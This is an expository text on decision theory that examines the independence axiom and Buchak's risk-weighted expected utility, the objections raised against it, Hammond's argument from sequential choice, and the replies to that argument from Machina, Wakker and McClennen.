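A defender of independence will say that the probability of a layer already measures how much it should count. To the investor, this only restates the axiom. But Buchak's argument won't convert the defender either, because they disagree about whether the weighting of layers is a matter of taste. The argument does explain how someone could choose as Allais's prudent person does while consistently pursuing stable goals.

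### Joyce: fear of loss and forgone money

The philosopher James Joyce attributed Allais's choices to two irrational tendencies. People hate losing what they already regard as theirs, and the wording of a problem influences what they regard as theirs. Someone offered a sure million may think of it as already in hand and see the gamble's chance of nothing as a loss. Joyce argued that these tendencies, together with expected utility, produce the choices without any risk function.

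In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) agrees that the tendencies are irrational and that some people may choose as they do because of them. The evidence on people's reasons is thin. In a 2003 study, Adam Oliver gave 38 people health versions of the problems, and 14 made Allais's choices. Of the seven who explained both choices, two gave reasons that suggest rank-dependence, two gave reasons like Joyce's and three gave a mixture. Seven people are too few to show which motive is more common. But Buchak's argument requires only that a person could make the choices for the better reason, and Joyce's explanation does not rule that out.

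In Joyce's second objection, Jacob values money at face value and has the risk function r(p) = p². One bookmaker offers him, for 10¢, a bet that pays $1 if an event with probability 0.3 occurs. A second bookmaker will pay him 50¢ to take the other side of that bet. If Jacob accepts both offers, the bets cancel and he is 40¢ richer whatever happens. But on its own the first bet is worth only 9¢ to him, and he would want at least 51¢ to take on the second. Judging each offer separately, he turns both down and forgoes the 40¢.

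Buchak answers that if Jacob knows both offers are coming, he should judge them together. He prefers accepting both to every other plan, so he buys the first bet as a step in that plan. Joyce had expected a different reply, in which Jacob lowers his price for the second bet merely because he has turned down the first. Buchak agrees that this would be unreasonable. If Jacob does not know about the second offer, he may miss out on the 40¢, but he does not knowingly refuse free money.

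The reply is fair, because someone who maximises expected utility with a curved utility function for money also has to take her other bets into account. But it relies on Jacob carrying out a plan over time.

### When a prize is itself a gamble

In expected utility theory, a gamble within a larger gamble always contributes its own expected utility, but in Buchak's theory its contribution depends on the rest of the larger gamble. Two sets of critics have shown that this dependence can be awkward.

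Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg point out that a prize of $1 million is itself a gamble over the lives the money might lead to, since the house it buys may come with a lifelong friend next door or with lead in the soil. They replaced each of Allais's prizes with a bell-shaped range of utilities, centred on 0, 1 and 2. Once the standard deviation of each range reaches 0.2, no risk function that raises p to a fixed power produces Allais's choices. With a standard deviation of 0.1, powers between 2.05 and 2.9 do. But a range that narrow means the person assigns a probability of 0.9999999999999 to the million making her life better.

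Buchak replies that the ranges should be skewed, because a million mainly makes the worst lives less likely. With suitably skewed ranges, and with $5 million worth 1.3 times as much as $1 million, r(p) = p² gives Allais's choices for standard deviations up to 0.17. This shows that the choices can fit the theory, though Buchak says the numbers are speculative. The other reply is more persuasive: people answering Allais's questions treat the sums as final prizes, as one does in a thought experiment. Their reasoning then fits the theory, but it may not carry over to real money.

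Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, raises a related practical objection, as well as one about choices made in stages. In Briggs's example, a buyer considers a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping, which may contain an unwanted additive. The cursed results have utilities from −50 to −30 and the others from 10 to 30. Someone who maximises expected utility can calculate one expected utility for "cursed" and one for "not cursed", then ignore the details. Briggs argues that Buchak's chooser cannot simplify decisions this way.

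Buchak shows in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that this is only partly right. Every cursed result is worse than every uncursed one, so the formula splits into one part for cursed results and one for uncursed results, and the buyer can consider them separately. She cannot do the same with "topping" and "no topping", because results with and without a topping alternate in the ranking. Buchak accepts this as a real drawback. It makes the theory harder to use, which matters to people who can never describe their options completely, but it doesn't show that someone who manages to follow the theory is irrational.

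### Pettigrew: redescription and accuracy

Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. Pettigrew redescribes each outcome as a pair, the result and the lottery it came from, and assigns the pair a new utility that includes the weight the risk function gives the result. The table applies this method to an example of Buchak's with r(p) = p².

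| Result | Probability | Utility | New utility | New utility if all utilities start 3 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.3 | 3 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 5 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Best | 0.4 | 6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The average of the new utilities is 4.14, which equals the risk-weighted value of the lottery, but the best result now has the lowest number. The last column, where all utilities are lowered by 3, is worse for Pettigrew. This change only moves the zero point and leaves the person's preferences over lotteries the same, yet the new utility of the worst result goes from above that of the best result to below it. Buchak concludes that the new utilities do not measure anything recognisable in the person's preferences, and that they mix how much the person values a result with how much weight she gives it.

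Even if the redescription worked, it would not help someone who thinks the investor is irrational, because it makes her preferences a special case of expected utility maximisation.

Pettigrew's other argument, however, is meant to show that something is wrong with her. He treats the value a person gives an option as an estimate of the utility it will yield. Suppose a bet on heads pays 100 units of utility if a fair coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, and a bet on tails does the reverse. An expected utility maximiser values each bet at 50, and someone with r(p) = p² values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet will be worth 100 and the other 0, so the squared errors add up to 50² + 50² = 5,000 for the first person and 75² + 25² = 6,250 for the second. Pettigrew proves that if a person does not value options at their expected utility, some set of expected utilities is closer than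 her valuations to the actual utilities in every state.

Squaring penalises large errors heavily, which favours averages. If we add the errors without squaring them, both people in the example are off by 100 and the disadvantage disappears. Buchak mainly replies that the value of an option ranks it by how well it serves a person's goals and is not meant to be an estimate. Someone who cares more about bad results has no reason to treat all errors alike. So the argument depends on a premise that the investor can reject for the same reason that she rejects independence. But she does have to give up the attractive idea that by valuing a gamble she is trying to predict how well it will turn out.

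### A coin toss between equals

The investor is indifferent between £25 for certain and an even chance of £100 or nothing. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of the two she gets. She then has a 1/4 chance of £100, a 1/2 chance of £25 and a 1/4 chance of nothing, which by her rule is worth 0.75² × £25 + 0.25² × £75 = £18.75. She would therefore pay up to £6.25 to have either option without the toss, even though she is indifferent between them.

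Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk-aversion*, consider this a serious fault. They argue that betweenness is a compelling requirement of reason, and that philosophers have overlooked it. They also object that neither expected utility theory nor Buchak's lets a person's attitude to risk depend on the stakes. In Buchak's theory, for instance, the risk function depends only on probabilities and applies equally to loose change and to millions. (Someone can still be more cautious with millions in either theory, but only because of how her utility changes with money.)

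Their alternative is *weighted-linear utility*, an older theory from economics that they reinterpret as a norm. Every outcome has a weight w as well as a utility u, and a lottery is worth the weighted average

V(L) = (p₁w₁u₁ + … + pₙwₙuₙ) / (p₁w₁ + … + pₙwₙ)

If all the weights are equal, this is expected utility. To get Allais's choices with utilities of 0, 1 and 2, we can give "nothing" a weight of 12 and both prizes a weight of 1. The three-way gamble is then worth 1.09/1.11, or about 0.98, which is less than the sure million's value of 1. In problem 2, the 10 per cent chance is worth about 0.018 and the 11 per cent chance about 0.010. The theory satisfies betweenness because the value of a mixture is a weighted average of the values of its parts. It violates independence because a lottery with heavily weighted outcomes counts for more in a mixture than in proportion to its probability.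 Because the weights belong to outcomes, a person can give ruin a large weight and all small sums the same weight.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how convincing betweenness is. Paying £6.25 to avoid the toss looks odd, but the investor can explain that the toss combines the two options into a lottery whose chances fit together badly. The person choosing a holiday for two friends violates betweenness in the other direction, by preferring a toss to either of two trips she likes equally. Someone who cares about the whole pattern of chances will therefore find betweenness no more obvious than independence. Betweenness may appeal more to people who want to allow Allais's choices but think that randomising between equally good options is pointless.

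### Apples, oranges and gaps in preference

Incomplete preferences, like attitudes to risk, can conflict with independence. Lederman (2023) derives such a conflict in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. A consumer wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. The trade (4, −2) gives her four apples and takes away two oranges. She does not prefer the trade to keeping what she has, or keeping what she has to the trade, and she is not indifferent between them. The same is true of (−2, 4).

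Under Lederman's principle of *Negative Dominance*, a person who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The consumer prefers neither trade to keeping what she has, (0, 0), so under this principle she should not prefer an even chance of the two trades to (0, 0) either. If preferences are complete, the principle implies only that one lottery cannot be better than another if its best outcome is no better than the other's worst, which nobody disputes.

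Suppose also that she is neutral about risk when only one kind of fruit is at stake, so that an even chance of gaining or losing four apples is as good to her as no change. Independence then leads to a contradiction in four steps:

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four apples is as good as (0, 0), and so is the same gamble on oranges. By independence, an even mix of the two gambles is as good as (0, 0). It gives (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) equal chances.
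2. Add four oranges to the second of these outcomes and four apples to the last. The lottery over (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, −4) is better, so she prefers it to (0, 0).
3. Two of the outcomes contain a gain of four oranges, and an even chance of those two is as good as (−2, 4). The other two contain a gain of four apples, and an even chance of them is as good as (4, −2). By independence, she prefers an even chance of (−2, 4) and (4, −2) to (0, 0).
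4. She prefers neither (−2, 4) nor (4, −2) to (0, 0), so Negative Dominance forbids this preference.

Lederman proves versions of the result in which a large enough gain in one fruit makes up for a loss of the other, and versions in which the consumer dislikes risk. The result therefore does not depend on her refusing all exchanges between fruits or being neutral about risk. Lederman also constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up full independence.

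Lederman defends Negative Dominance on the grounds that the consumer will take home only one of the lottery's outcomes, not the lottery itself. Samuelson had appealed to the same fact, that prizes exclude one another, to defend independence, which conflicts with Negative Dominance.

But a defender of independence has a good reply. The lottery gives the consumer, on average, one more apple and one more orange. At any positive rate of exchange she might settle on, the lottery would therefore have a higher expected value than keeping what she has, and at least one of the two trades would be an improvement, even though she cannot say which. That is a reason to prefer the lottery and to reject Negative Dominance. A defender can also insist that rational preferences are complete, though the consumer's uncertainty about fruit hardly looks like an error. So Lederman's result shows that someone may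 have grounds for doubting independence unrelated to Allais or to fear of risk, but it does not refute the axiom.

### What a coherent rival proves

Buchak has proved a theorem like von Neumann and Morgenstern's for the risk-weighted theory. If a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, which are together strictly weaker than those for expected utility, she can be represented as having a unique set of probabilities, a unique risk function, and a utility function that is unique except for its zero point and unit. So preferences like the investor's can violate independence and still be systematic enough for a theory of rational choice.

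The theorem does not show that her choices are rational. It applies equally to someone whose risk function is p¹⁰⁰, who values a 99 per cent chance of a prize, and otherwise nothing, at about 37 per cent of the prize's utility. Many people would call that unreasonable, although it is just as coherent. Buchak can answer that expected utility theory is no stricter, since it allows someone with a strange enough utility function to prefer a sure dollar to a 99 per cent chance of a million. The comparison is fair, and it counts against anyone who treats the coherence of expected utility theory as proof that reason requires it.

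We cannot choose between the rival theories on grounds of coherence either, since both are consistent. Williamson and Bottomley's theory forbids the investor to pay to avoid a coin toss between options she values equally, while Buchak's allows it. Defenders of independence still need a premise that the investor has reason to accept, and since the late 1980s they have looked for one in how she chooses when decisions come in stages.

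## 1988: deriving the axiom from choices made in stages

Many decisions come in stages, with people choosing, seeing what happens, and then choosing again. By the end of the 1960s several theorists had noticed that such decisions raise a problem for someone who violates independence. She can make a plan and then want to do something else when the time comes to carry it out, although nothing has happened that she had not allowed for. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond published a theorem that anyone who avoids such changes of plan, and meets a few further conditions, must satisfy the axiom.

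### Decision trees

A decision tree is a diagram of a decision made in stages. At a *choice node* the person picks a branch, and at a *chance node* the branch is random, with known probabilities. Every path ends in an outcome. A *plan* specifies which branch she will take at each choice node she might reach, so every plan is equivalent to a lottery over outcomes.

Suppose the traveller can wait to book until she knows whether the strike will go ahead. The tree then starts with a chance node. If there is a strike, she stays at home. Otherwise, she chooses between Cardiff and Bangkok. The plan "Cardiff, if there is no strike" gives her an even chance of Cardiff or home, which is the same lottery as booking Cardiff now.

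Theorists used to treat a whole decision tree as a single choice among plans. In *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (Mongin, 2019), Hammond traces this practice to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who imagined a player privately telling an umpire her entire strategy and leaving the umpire to carry it out. The traveller has no umpire, so when she reaches the choice between Cardiff and Bangkok, she can think again and may not do what she planned.

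### Raiffa's urn

In 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa turned Allais's problems into a decision of this kind. Lotito describes the set-up in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. An urn contains 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and at nine o'clock a person draws one. If it is orange, she receives a fixed prize. If it is white, she chooses between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing. At 8.55 she has to announce what she would choose after drawing a white ball. At 9.05, if she has drawn a white ball, she makes the choice.

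Each announcement amounts to one of Allais's four options.

| Fixed prize for an orange ball | She announces the million | She announces the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Sure million | Three-way gamble |
| Nothing | 11 per cent chance of $1 million | 10 per cent chance of $5 million |

Someone with Allais's preferences announces the million if the fixed prize is $1 million, and the gamble if the fixed prize is nothing. Raiffa asked two questions. Once you have drawn a white ball, would your choice depend on what you would have received for an orange one? And would your announcement at 8.55 differ from your choice at 9.05? A person who answers no to both cannot choose as Allais did. Her choice at 9.05 is the same whatever the fixed prize, and her announcements match that choice, so she makes the same announcement in both cases.

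If she keeps Allais's preferences and answers no only to the first question, she will go back on one of her announcements. Which one depends on whether she prefers the gamble to a certain $1 million. If, like Savage, she prefers the certain million, she will announce the gamble when the fixed prize is nothing, but take the million after a white ball. Buchak's chooser, who squares probabilities and has utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three sums, prefers the gamble, which she values at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, compared with 1 for the million. When the fixed prize is $1 million, she announces the million, which would guarantee her $1 million, but switches to the gamble after a white ball.

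The urn example is harder for Allais's prudent person to answer than Savage's table of tickets. When Savage told her to ignore tickets 12 to 100, she could reply that they determine whether the million is guaranteed. She can't give that reply at 9.05, because she is holding a white ball and can have a million for certain whatever the fixed prize was. If certainty is what she cares about, she should take the million in both versions. Allais's other reason, that the chances in a lottery complement one another, explains her announcements, but she then has to say whether it still applies after the draw.

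### Hammond's route to the theorem

Hammond came to the problem from the study of changing tastes. Lotito retells his 1976 example, in which someone is considering an addictive drug. She would most like to try it and then stop, and would rather not start than become an addict. But once she has started, she will prefer to go on, so she will not carry out the plan she now likes best.

He also wanted a better argument for transitivity than the money pump. He told Mongin that the money pump argument usually leaves out the fact that a person may become less willing to pay for each swap as she gets poorer. In 1977 he published an argument based on trees without chance nodes. In 1980, on his way from a congress in Aix-en-Provence to a conference in Caen, he realised that applying the same idea to trees with chance nodes would give the independence axiom.

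### The derivation

Take any lotteries A, B and C and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1. The person reaches a choice between A and B with probability p, and otherwise she gets C. Suppose she violates independence by preferring A to B, but BpC to ApC.

1. She has two plans: to take A if she reaches the choice, or to take B.
2. By reduction, she values the plan to take A exactly as she values ApC, and the plan to take B exactly as she values BpC.
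3. She prefers BpC, so her best plan is to take B.
4. *Dynamic consistency* requires her to carry out, at each later choice, the plan she judged best at the start. So on reaching the choice she takes B.
5. *Decision-tree separability* is the principle that what is rational at a choice depends only on what can still be reached from it. She can still reach A and B. She can no longer reach C, so it does not count.
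6. Her preferences have not changed since the start, and she prefers A to B. So on reaching the choice she takes A.
7. She cannot take both.

The investor who averages the lower result of two plays shows the conflict in numbers. Let A be £30 for certain, B an even chance of £100 or nothing, C £100 for certain, and p one half. Before the coin lands, the plan to take B is worth £56.25 to her and the plan to take A only £47.50. If she reaches the choice, B is worth £25 and A £30. If she then switches to A, she ends up with a plan that she valued at £8.75 less than one she could have followed. (Gustafsson and others later added offers of money, so that such an agent pays for something she could have kept for free.)

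Seven steps rule out a reversal of preference, but the axiom also rules out preferring A to B while being indifferent between ApC and BpC. To cover ties, Hammond used a rule that lists every acceptable option at each choice. If she prefers A to B, only A is acceptable on arrival, so only ApC is acceptable at the start, and she prefers it to BpC. If she is indifferent between A and B, both are acceptable on arrival, so she is indifferent between ApC and BpC. If she prefers B to A, she prefers BpC to ApC. She therefore prefers ApC to BpC if and only if she prefers A to B, which is the independence axiom. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, derive this with just two small trees, one offering the choice between A and B directly and the other after a chance event.

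### What the argument assumes

Hammond proved the general theorem in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988) and restated it in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992), reducing its premises to three axioms. *Unrestricted domain* requires the rule to cover every finite tree that can be built from the given outcomes. *Consistency in continuation subtrees* requires the rule to select the same options at a node whether the node lies inside a larger tree or starts its own. *Consequentialism* requires the rule to lead to the same lotteries in any two trees that make the same lotteries available, however differently the trees branch.

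The names cause confusion because Hammond sometimes uses "dynamic consistency" for his consistency axiom, which this account calls separability and Machina calls "consequentialism". Hammond's three axioms contain several assumptions that people often leave unstated.

| Assumption | Where Hammond makes it | Who would break it |
|---|---|---|
| A rule for every finite tree | Unrestricted domain | Someone whose rule covers only trees she expects to meet |
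| At least one acceptable option at every choice | Definition of the rule | Someone who finds every option unacceptable |
| Stable preferences | Consistency, because one rule applies at all times | The drug user, whose tastes change on the way |
| Decision-tree separability | Consistency | Someone who still counts a chance that is gone |
| Dynamic consistency | Consequentialism | Someone who plans to take B and takes A |
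| Reduction of compound lotteries | Consequentialism | Someone who would pay to avoid the suspense of a draw in stages |

Hammond's consequentialism includes both dynamic consistency and reduction because the staged tree offers the same final probabilities as a single choice between ApC and BpC. The person must therefore end up with the same option whether she chooses in stages or all at once. In the interview, Hammond says that his argument relies on consequentialism far more than on any other axiom.

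Requiring a rule to cover every tree is a strong demand, since most trees will never come up. Hammond requires it because he thinks a complete theory should be able to handle even purely hypothetical problems. The proof depends on this requirement because it must construct a suitable tree for any A, B, C and p.

Hammond also excludes chance branches with a probability of zero. If the choice between A and B lay on such a branch, both plans would give C. Both plans would then be acceptable, so A and B would both have to be acceptable when the person reached that choice. Since A and B could be any two lotteries, the person would have to be indifferent between all lotteries.

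### What follows, and what needs continuity

Besides independence, the same axioms imply that the rule ranks all lotteries completely and transitively. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Offered all three at once, she must find at least one acceptable, say A. Now suppose she first chooses between taking B and going on to a choice between A and C. By separability, she would take only C at the second choice, so she can never end up with A. But this tree offers the same three lotteries as the single choice, so by Hammond's consequentialism A should still be a possible result. If she finds B or C acceptable instead, a similar tree rules it out, so circular preferences violate the axioms.

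Completeness needs less argument. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo 2026) presents a summary of the theorem, approved by Hammond, which notes that the framework assumes the rule always selects at least one option. Offered two options, a person will find one or both acceptable, and the theorem counts "both" as indifference, even if she finds the two impossible to compare and picks arbitrarily. The theorem therefore shows how we can describe her behaviour, but it doesn't show that she has compared the options.

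But the axioms do restrict people with gaps in their preferences. Lederman's consumer can't compare keeping her fruit with trading two oranges for four apples or for five, though she prefers five apples to four. Suppose she can either take the five-apple trade or go on to a choice between the four-apple trade and keeping her fruit. She may go on, because keeping her fruit is acceptable, and then accept the four-apple trade. She would never have accepted it with the better trade on the same menu, so she violates Hammond's consequentialism if she picks freely at each stage. Someone who thinks such gaps are reasonable therefore has a reason, unrelated to risk, to doubt the axioms.

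Hammond shows that the three axioms imply no more than a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence, since anyone who always chooses by such a ranking satisfies all three. The axioms therefore do not imply expected utility. The traveller fits Hammond's counterexample if she always prefers the ticket with the higher chance of Cardiff, however small the difference, and considers the chance of Bangkok only to break ties. She satisfies independence, because mixing two tickets with a third in the same proportion shrinks the differences between them but never reverses them. But she prefers a ticket with even a one-in-a-billion chance of Cardiff, and otherwise Amsterdam, to a sure trip to Bangkok. If the chance of Cardiff is zero, she prefers Bangkok. She is never indifferent between the two, whatever the chance of Cardiff, so nobody can measure her utility for Bangkok.

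Hammond excludes her by adding a continuity axiom for behaviour in trees. If an option remains acceptable as the probabilities in a tree approach certain positive values, it must also be acceptable at those values. With this addition, the rule maximises expected utility.

Hammond's *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022) extends the theorem to decision trees in which some events have no known probability. The extended theorem's premises also imply a form of the sure-thing principle, so they count against Ellsberg's choices as well as Allais's.

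### Why trees seemed better than intuition

Earlier defenders had mostly asked people to consider independence or the sure-thing principle and find it obvious, but Allais considered both and found neither obvious. Hammond writes in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* that the new approach derives two controversial axioms from "apparently weaker and possibly more appealing" ones. The new axioms concern how a person acts when she can reconsider, as she can in most real decisions, and none of them refers to mixing two lotteries with a third.

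They also start from something that critics of independence seemed to accept. Levi (2012) explains in *Consequentialism and sequential choice* that Hammond thought much of the controversy would end once people saw what the "almost unquestioned" idea that acts are valued by their consequences implies for choices in stages. Allais's prudent person judges options by where they may lead, but she can still think that the consequences of an act form a whole lottery, whose parts she should not value separately. Hammond needs the stronger assumption that she must apply the idea afresh at every node, to the part of the tree that remains.

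In the 2022 version, Hammond instead motivates the argument by the avoidance of regret. He means regret over a mistake that one could have foreseen, not over bad luck, which anyone may feel after a sensible gamble. He illustrates this with Savage's example of a car that costs $2,134.56 without a radio and $2,228.41 with one. The difference looks trivial to the buyer until he asks whether he would pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car, and realizes he would not.

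The comparison fits someone who overlooked how Allais's two problems are related better than it fits the investor. The buyer has no reason to think that a radio is worth more when it comes with a new car, and he withdraws his choice once he sees the price by itself. The investor does have a reason to value B more before the coin lands, because the chance of £100 makes the whole lottery steadier. She can foresee that she will want to switch, but she cannot tell from this alone whether the plan or the switch is the mistake.

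### Hammond's defence of separability

Hammond defends the separability axiom as "almost tautological". When a person arrives at a node, she really faces only the tree ahead. An earlier recommendation for that node no longer has any force if it differs from what she now judges best. We might as well define the right choice at the node as the right choice in the tree that starts there, and a rule defined this way satisfies the axiom automatically.

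This is convincing as a point about plans, since a plan that nobody enforces doesn't bind the person who made it. But it doesn't follow that a person's choice must be independent of what might have happened. The investor could face the choice between £30 and the gamble after a coin toss that might have won her £100, or with no coin toss before it. The tautology that she will do whatever she does in each case doesn't imply that she will make the same choice in both.

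Making separability true by definition would also only move the dispute to Hammond's other axiom, consequentialism. If the investor takes £30 on arrival, as she would with no coin toss, she satisfies the consistency axiom. But she then violates consequentialism, because choosing in stages gives her the mix of A and C, while in a single choice she would have picked the mix of B and C.

In the interview Hammond adds that anyone who treats the rest of a tree differently from a new tree should do the same in trees without chance nodes. He says they then lose Hammond's own argument for a transitive ranking, though Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen both still assume transitivity. The investor can answer that the two cases differ, because the chance of £100 was part of the lottery she held until the coin landed, while an option she turned down was never part of anything she held. She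 can also accept transitivity for another reason, such as the money-pump argument.

The other worry is harder to answer. If the past counts, a person facing any choice has to consider what came before it, including her own earlier resolutions. Before choosing between £30 and the gamble, the investor would have to know which coins might have landed differently, and how far back to look. Under separability she can ignore all this, so anyone who rejects separability has to explain which parts of the past matter.

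Hammond allows for the past by saying that if it matters that someone keeps a resolution, the consequences should include this. But this makes it harder to require a rule for every tree, because "taking B, as I had resolved to" would be one of the outcomes, and the rule would have to cover trees that lead to it even though nobody had resolved anything. The example of the parent with two children raised the same difficulty, with lotteries over results that did not come about by chance. And if the investor may include in each outcome the whole lottery it came from, the theorem no longer applies to the choices that were supposed to count against her.

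### Where a doubter has to object

Only some of the premises give the investor a way to avoid the conclusion. She cares only about final probabilities, so she accepts reduction. She uses the same formula before and after the toss, so her preferences are stable. She could say that her rule does not cover this tree, but the tree has only one coin toss and one easy choice, so refusing to consider it would look like an evasion. She could also admit that she will abandon her plan and take the £30, but then she gives up dynamic consistency and accepts a result that she ranked lower at the start.

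To keep both her preferences and her plan, she has to reject the fifth step of the derivation, where C drops out, as Machina and McClennen did. Once the coin has landed tails, she can no longer win the £100 that heads would have paid. According to Hammond's argument, she must then choose between £30 and an even chance of £100 or nothing as if there had never been a coin. To reject this, she has to maintain that the chance of £100 she had and lost is still a reason to take the gamble.

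## 1989 to 1998: which premise of the staged argument can be refused

Someone who violates independence can resist Hammond's argument by rejecting one of three premises. *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent 2002) shows that if a person's ranking of lotteries is complete, transitive and continuous, and she accepts reduction and decision-tree separability, then she is dynamically consistent if and only if she satisfies independence. So anyone with such a ranking who violates independence must sometimes violate reduction, separability or dynamic consistency. Between 1989 and 1998, economists and philosophers worked out what each choice involves.

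The investor who values a lottery at the average of the lower result in two independent plays can make any of the three. A coin toss pays her £100 on heads, and on tails she chooses between £30 and a 50% chance of £100.

| Premise she gives up | What she takes after tails | Value of that plan before the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | The gamble, as planned | £56.25 |
| Dynamic consistency | £30, although the plan to gamble was better | £47.50 |
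| Reduction | £30, as planned | £47.50, the most she can get when the draw comes in stages |

### Machina: a risk already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gave up separability. Gul and Lantto quote his view that, to someone with preferences like the investor's, a risk she ran that did not come true is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but not irrelevant. The word "consumed" suggests a comparison with meals. Someone who had fish for lunch may want something else for dinner, and nobody thinks she ought to choose dinner as if she had skipped lunch.

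In Machina's theory, a person's later preferences follow from her earlier ones. After an event of probability p, she prefers A to B if and only if she preferred ApC to BpC beforehand, where C is what she would have received had the event not occurred. Her later choices therefore always match her earlier ones, as *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* explains. The gamble's value to the investor after tails depends on what heads would have paid. She would want £41.67 for certain to give up the gamble if heads would have paid £100, but only £25 if heads would have paid nothing.

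Eichberger and Kelsey (1996), in *Uncertainty Aversion and Dynamic Consistency*, applied this rule to David Schmeidler's theory of choice without known probabilities. They found that someone who satisfies Schmeidler's axioms before she updates may violate them afterward, though she remains averse to uncertainty.

*Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences* (Border and Segal, 1994) is more awkward for Machina. It shows that a person who follows his rule comes close to maximising expected utility after an improbable event. Suppose the investor had a 99 per cent chance of £100 and a 1 per cent chance of having to choose between a sure sum and the gamble. If she does have to choose, she values the gamble at £49.87, almost its average payout of £50. (If the other 99 per cent would have paid nothing, she still values the gamble at £25, because her formula is flat near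 a zero chance.) Everybody's present situation is the result of many chance events and was very improbable beforehand. If all of those events count, Machina's chooser may rarely make Allais's choices outside thought experiments that assume no earlier chance events.

### Is Hammond's argument circular?

Machina's complaint against Hammond, again as Gul and Lantto quote it, is that separability is "a dynamic version of the very separability that non-expected utility maximizers reject". The charge can be made exact:

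1. By reduction, the plans to take A or B on arrival are worth the same to her as ApC and BpC.
2. By dynamic consistency, what she takes on arrival matches her preference between ApC and BpC.
3. By separability, what she takes on arrival does not depend on p or C.
4. So her preference between ApC and BpC does not depend on p or C, which is the independence axiom.

Given the first two steps (reduction and dynamic consistency), independence also implies separability, so the two principles are equivalent. A critic who accepts those steps but denies independence has therefore already denied separability.

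The best answer is that two claims can be equivalent given some background assumptions without being the same claim. Separability alone does not imply independence, since an investor who takes the £30 after tails satisfies separability but violates independence. The same charge would also apply to dynamic consistency, which is equivalent to independence for someone who accepts reduction and separability, yet hardly anybody calls dynamic consistency a restatement of the axiom.

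The investor needs more than her reason for doubting independence to reject separability. She planned to gamble because a chance of £100 on heads made the whole lottery steadier, but it no longer does so once the coin has landed tails. To justify gambling then, she must also claim that a chance she had and lost still counts. The comparison with meals was meant to support this claim, but lunch has lasting effects, such as a full stomach or a memory of eating fish. The comparison fails if the coin toss has no such effects. If the toss leaves her relieved or disappointed, that feeling belongs in the description of the outcome, and her choice may then satisfy independence.

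She can still say that she values the whole lottery she faced at the start, including the parts that did not happen. This view is consistent, and Hammond's argument gives her no reason to abandon it. But it is a view about the past, and most people who are drawn to Allais's choices have probably never considered it. So Hammond's argument is not circular for them, though it may be for Machina.

### Choices she would have made

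By 1997, giving up separability had become the most common reply to Hammond. Wakker's *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* (1997) shows that this reply has implications most of its supporters had not noticed. In his example, a coin toss leads to one of two choices. After tails, a person can take an even chance of $112 or nothing, an even chance of $100 or nothing, or $40 for certain. After heads, she can take only the last two options. Wakker values the plans with the version of prospect theory that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to people's choices.

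| After tails | After heads | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| $112 or nothing | $100 or nothing | 26.0 |
| $40 | $40 | 25.7 |
| $112 or nothing | $40 | 25.6 |
| $100 or nothing | $100 or nothing | 24.2 |
| $100 or nothing | $40 | 23.9 |
| $40 | $100 or nothing | 23.9 |

Without the $112 gamble, her best plan is to take $40 either way, so she takes $40 after tails. But if the $100 gamble had been her only option after heads, her best plan would have been to gamble either way, so she would have gambled after tails. Her choice after tails therefore depends on which options she would have had after heads and what she would have done with them.

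Earlier theorists had avoided this by treating her planned choice after heads as fixed. Wakker objects that the value of one option after tails then depends on which others are available. He leaves open whether his result is a better way to update preferences or an argument against giving up separability. Either way, a person has to decide how much of the past counts. Machina suggested that people can ignore events from long ago whose influence has faded. But the investor's formula uses only probabilities and prizes, so nothing in it makes the influence of past events fade with time.

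Wakker notes that this kind of dependence is obvious in game theory, where players must consider what would have happened had someone moved differently. Yet *Consequentialism in dynamic games* points out that game theorists have rarely discussed separability explicitly, although their standard models assume it. The paper distinguishes a version stated in terms of utilities from one stated in terms of preferences. The utility version implies the preference version, but the converse holds only under further conditions. A player's preferences can therefore ignore what is no longer possible and still not fit the utilities of a standard game.

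### McClennen: keeping to the plan

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen proposed *resolute choice*. The resolute person lists every plan, works out the lottery each one gives her, picks the best and carries it out. She treats her initial judgement as "dispositive of evaluation in the future" (McClennen, quoted in Lotito).

Machina and McClennen recommend the same actions but describe the investor differently. Machina's investor prefers the gamble after seeing tails. McClennen's resolute investor may prefer the £30, apart from her plan, but she gambles because she resolved to. She doesn't need Machina's claim that the lost chance affects how good the gamble is, but she has to explain why a resolution should outweigh what she would otherwise prefer.

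McClennen's main reason is that resolute people do better by their own standards. Before the toss, the resolute investor has a better plan than someone with the same preferences who expects to give in.

The reason is strong before the toss, but weaker after tails. By then the investor has already had the benefit of the better lottery, and keeping to the plan will not give her that benefit again. She could reply that only someone who would really keep to the plan could have had the better lottery in the first place. But this shows that it is good to be a person who keeps to plans, and it takes a further argument to show that each act of keeping to one is rational. (Gustafsson later raised detailed objections to resolute choice.)

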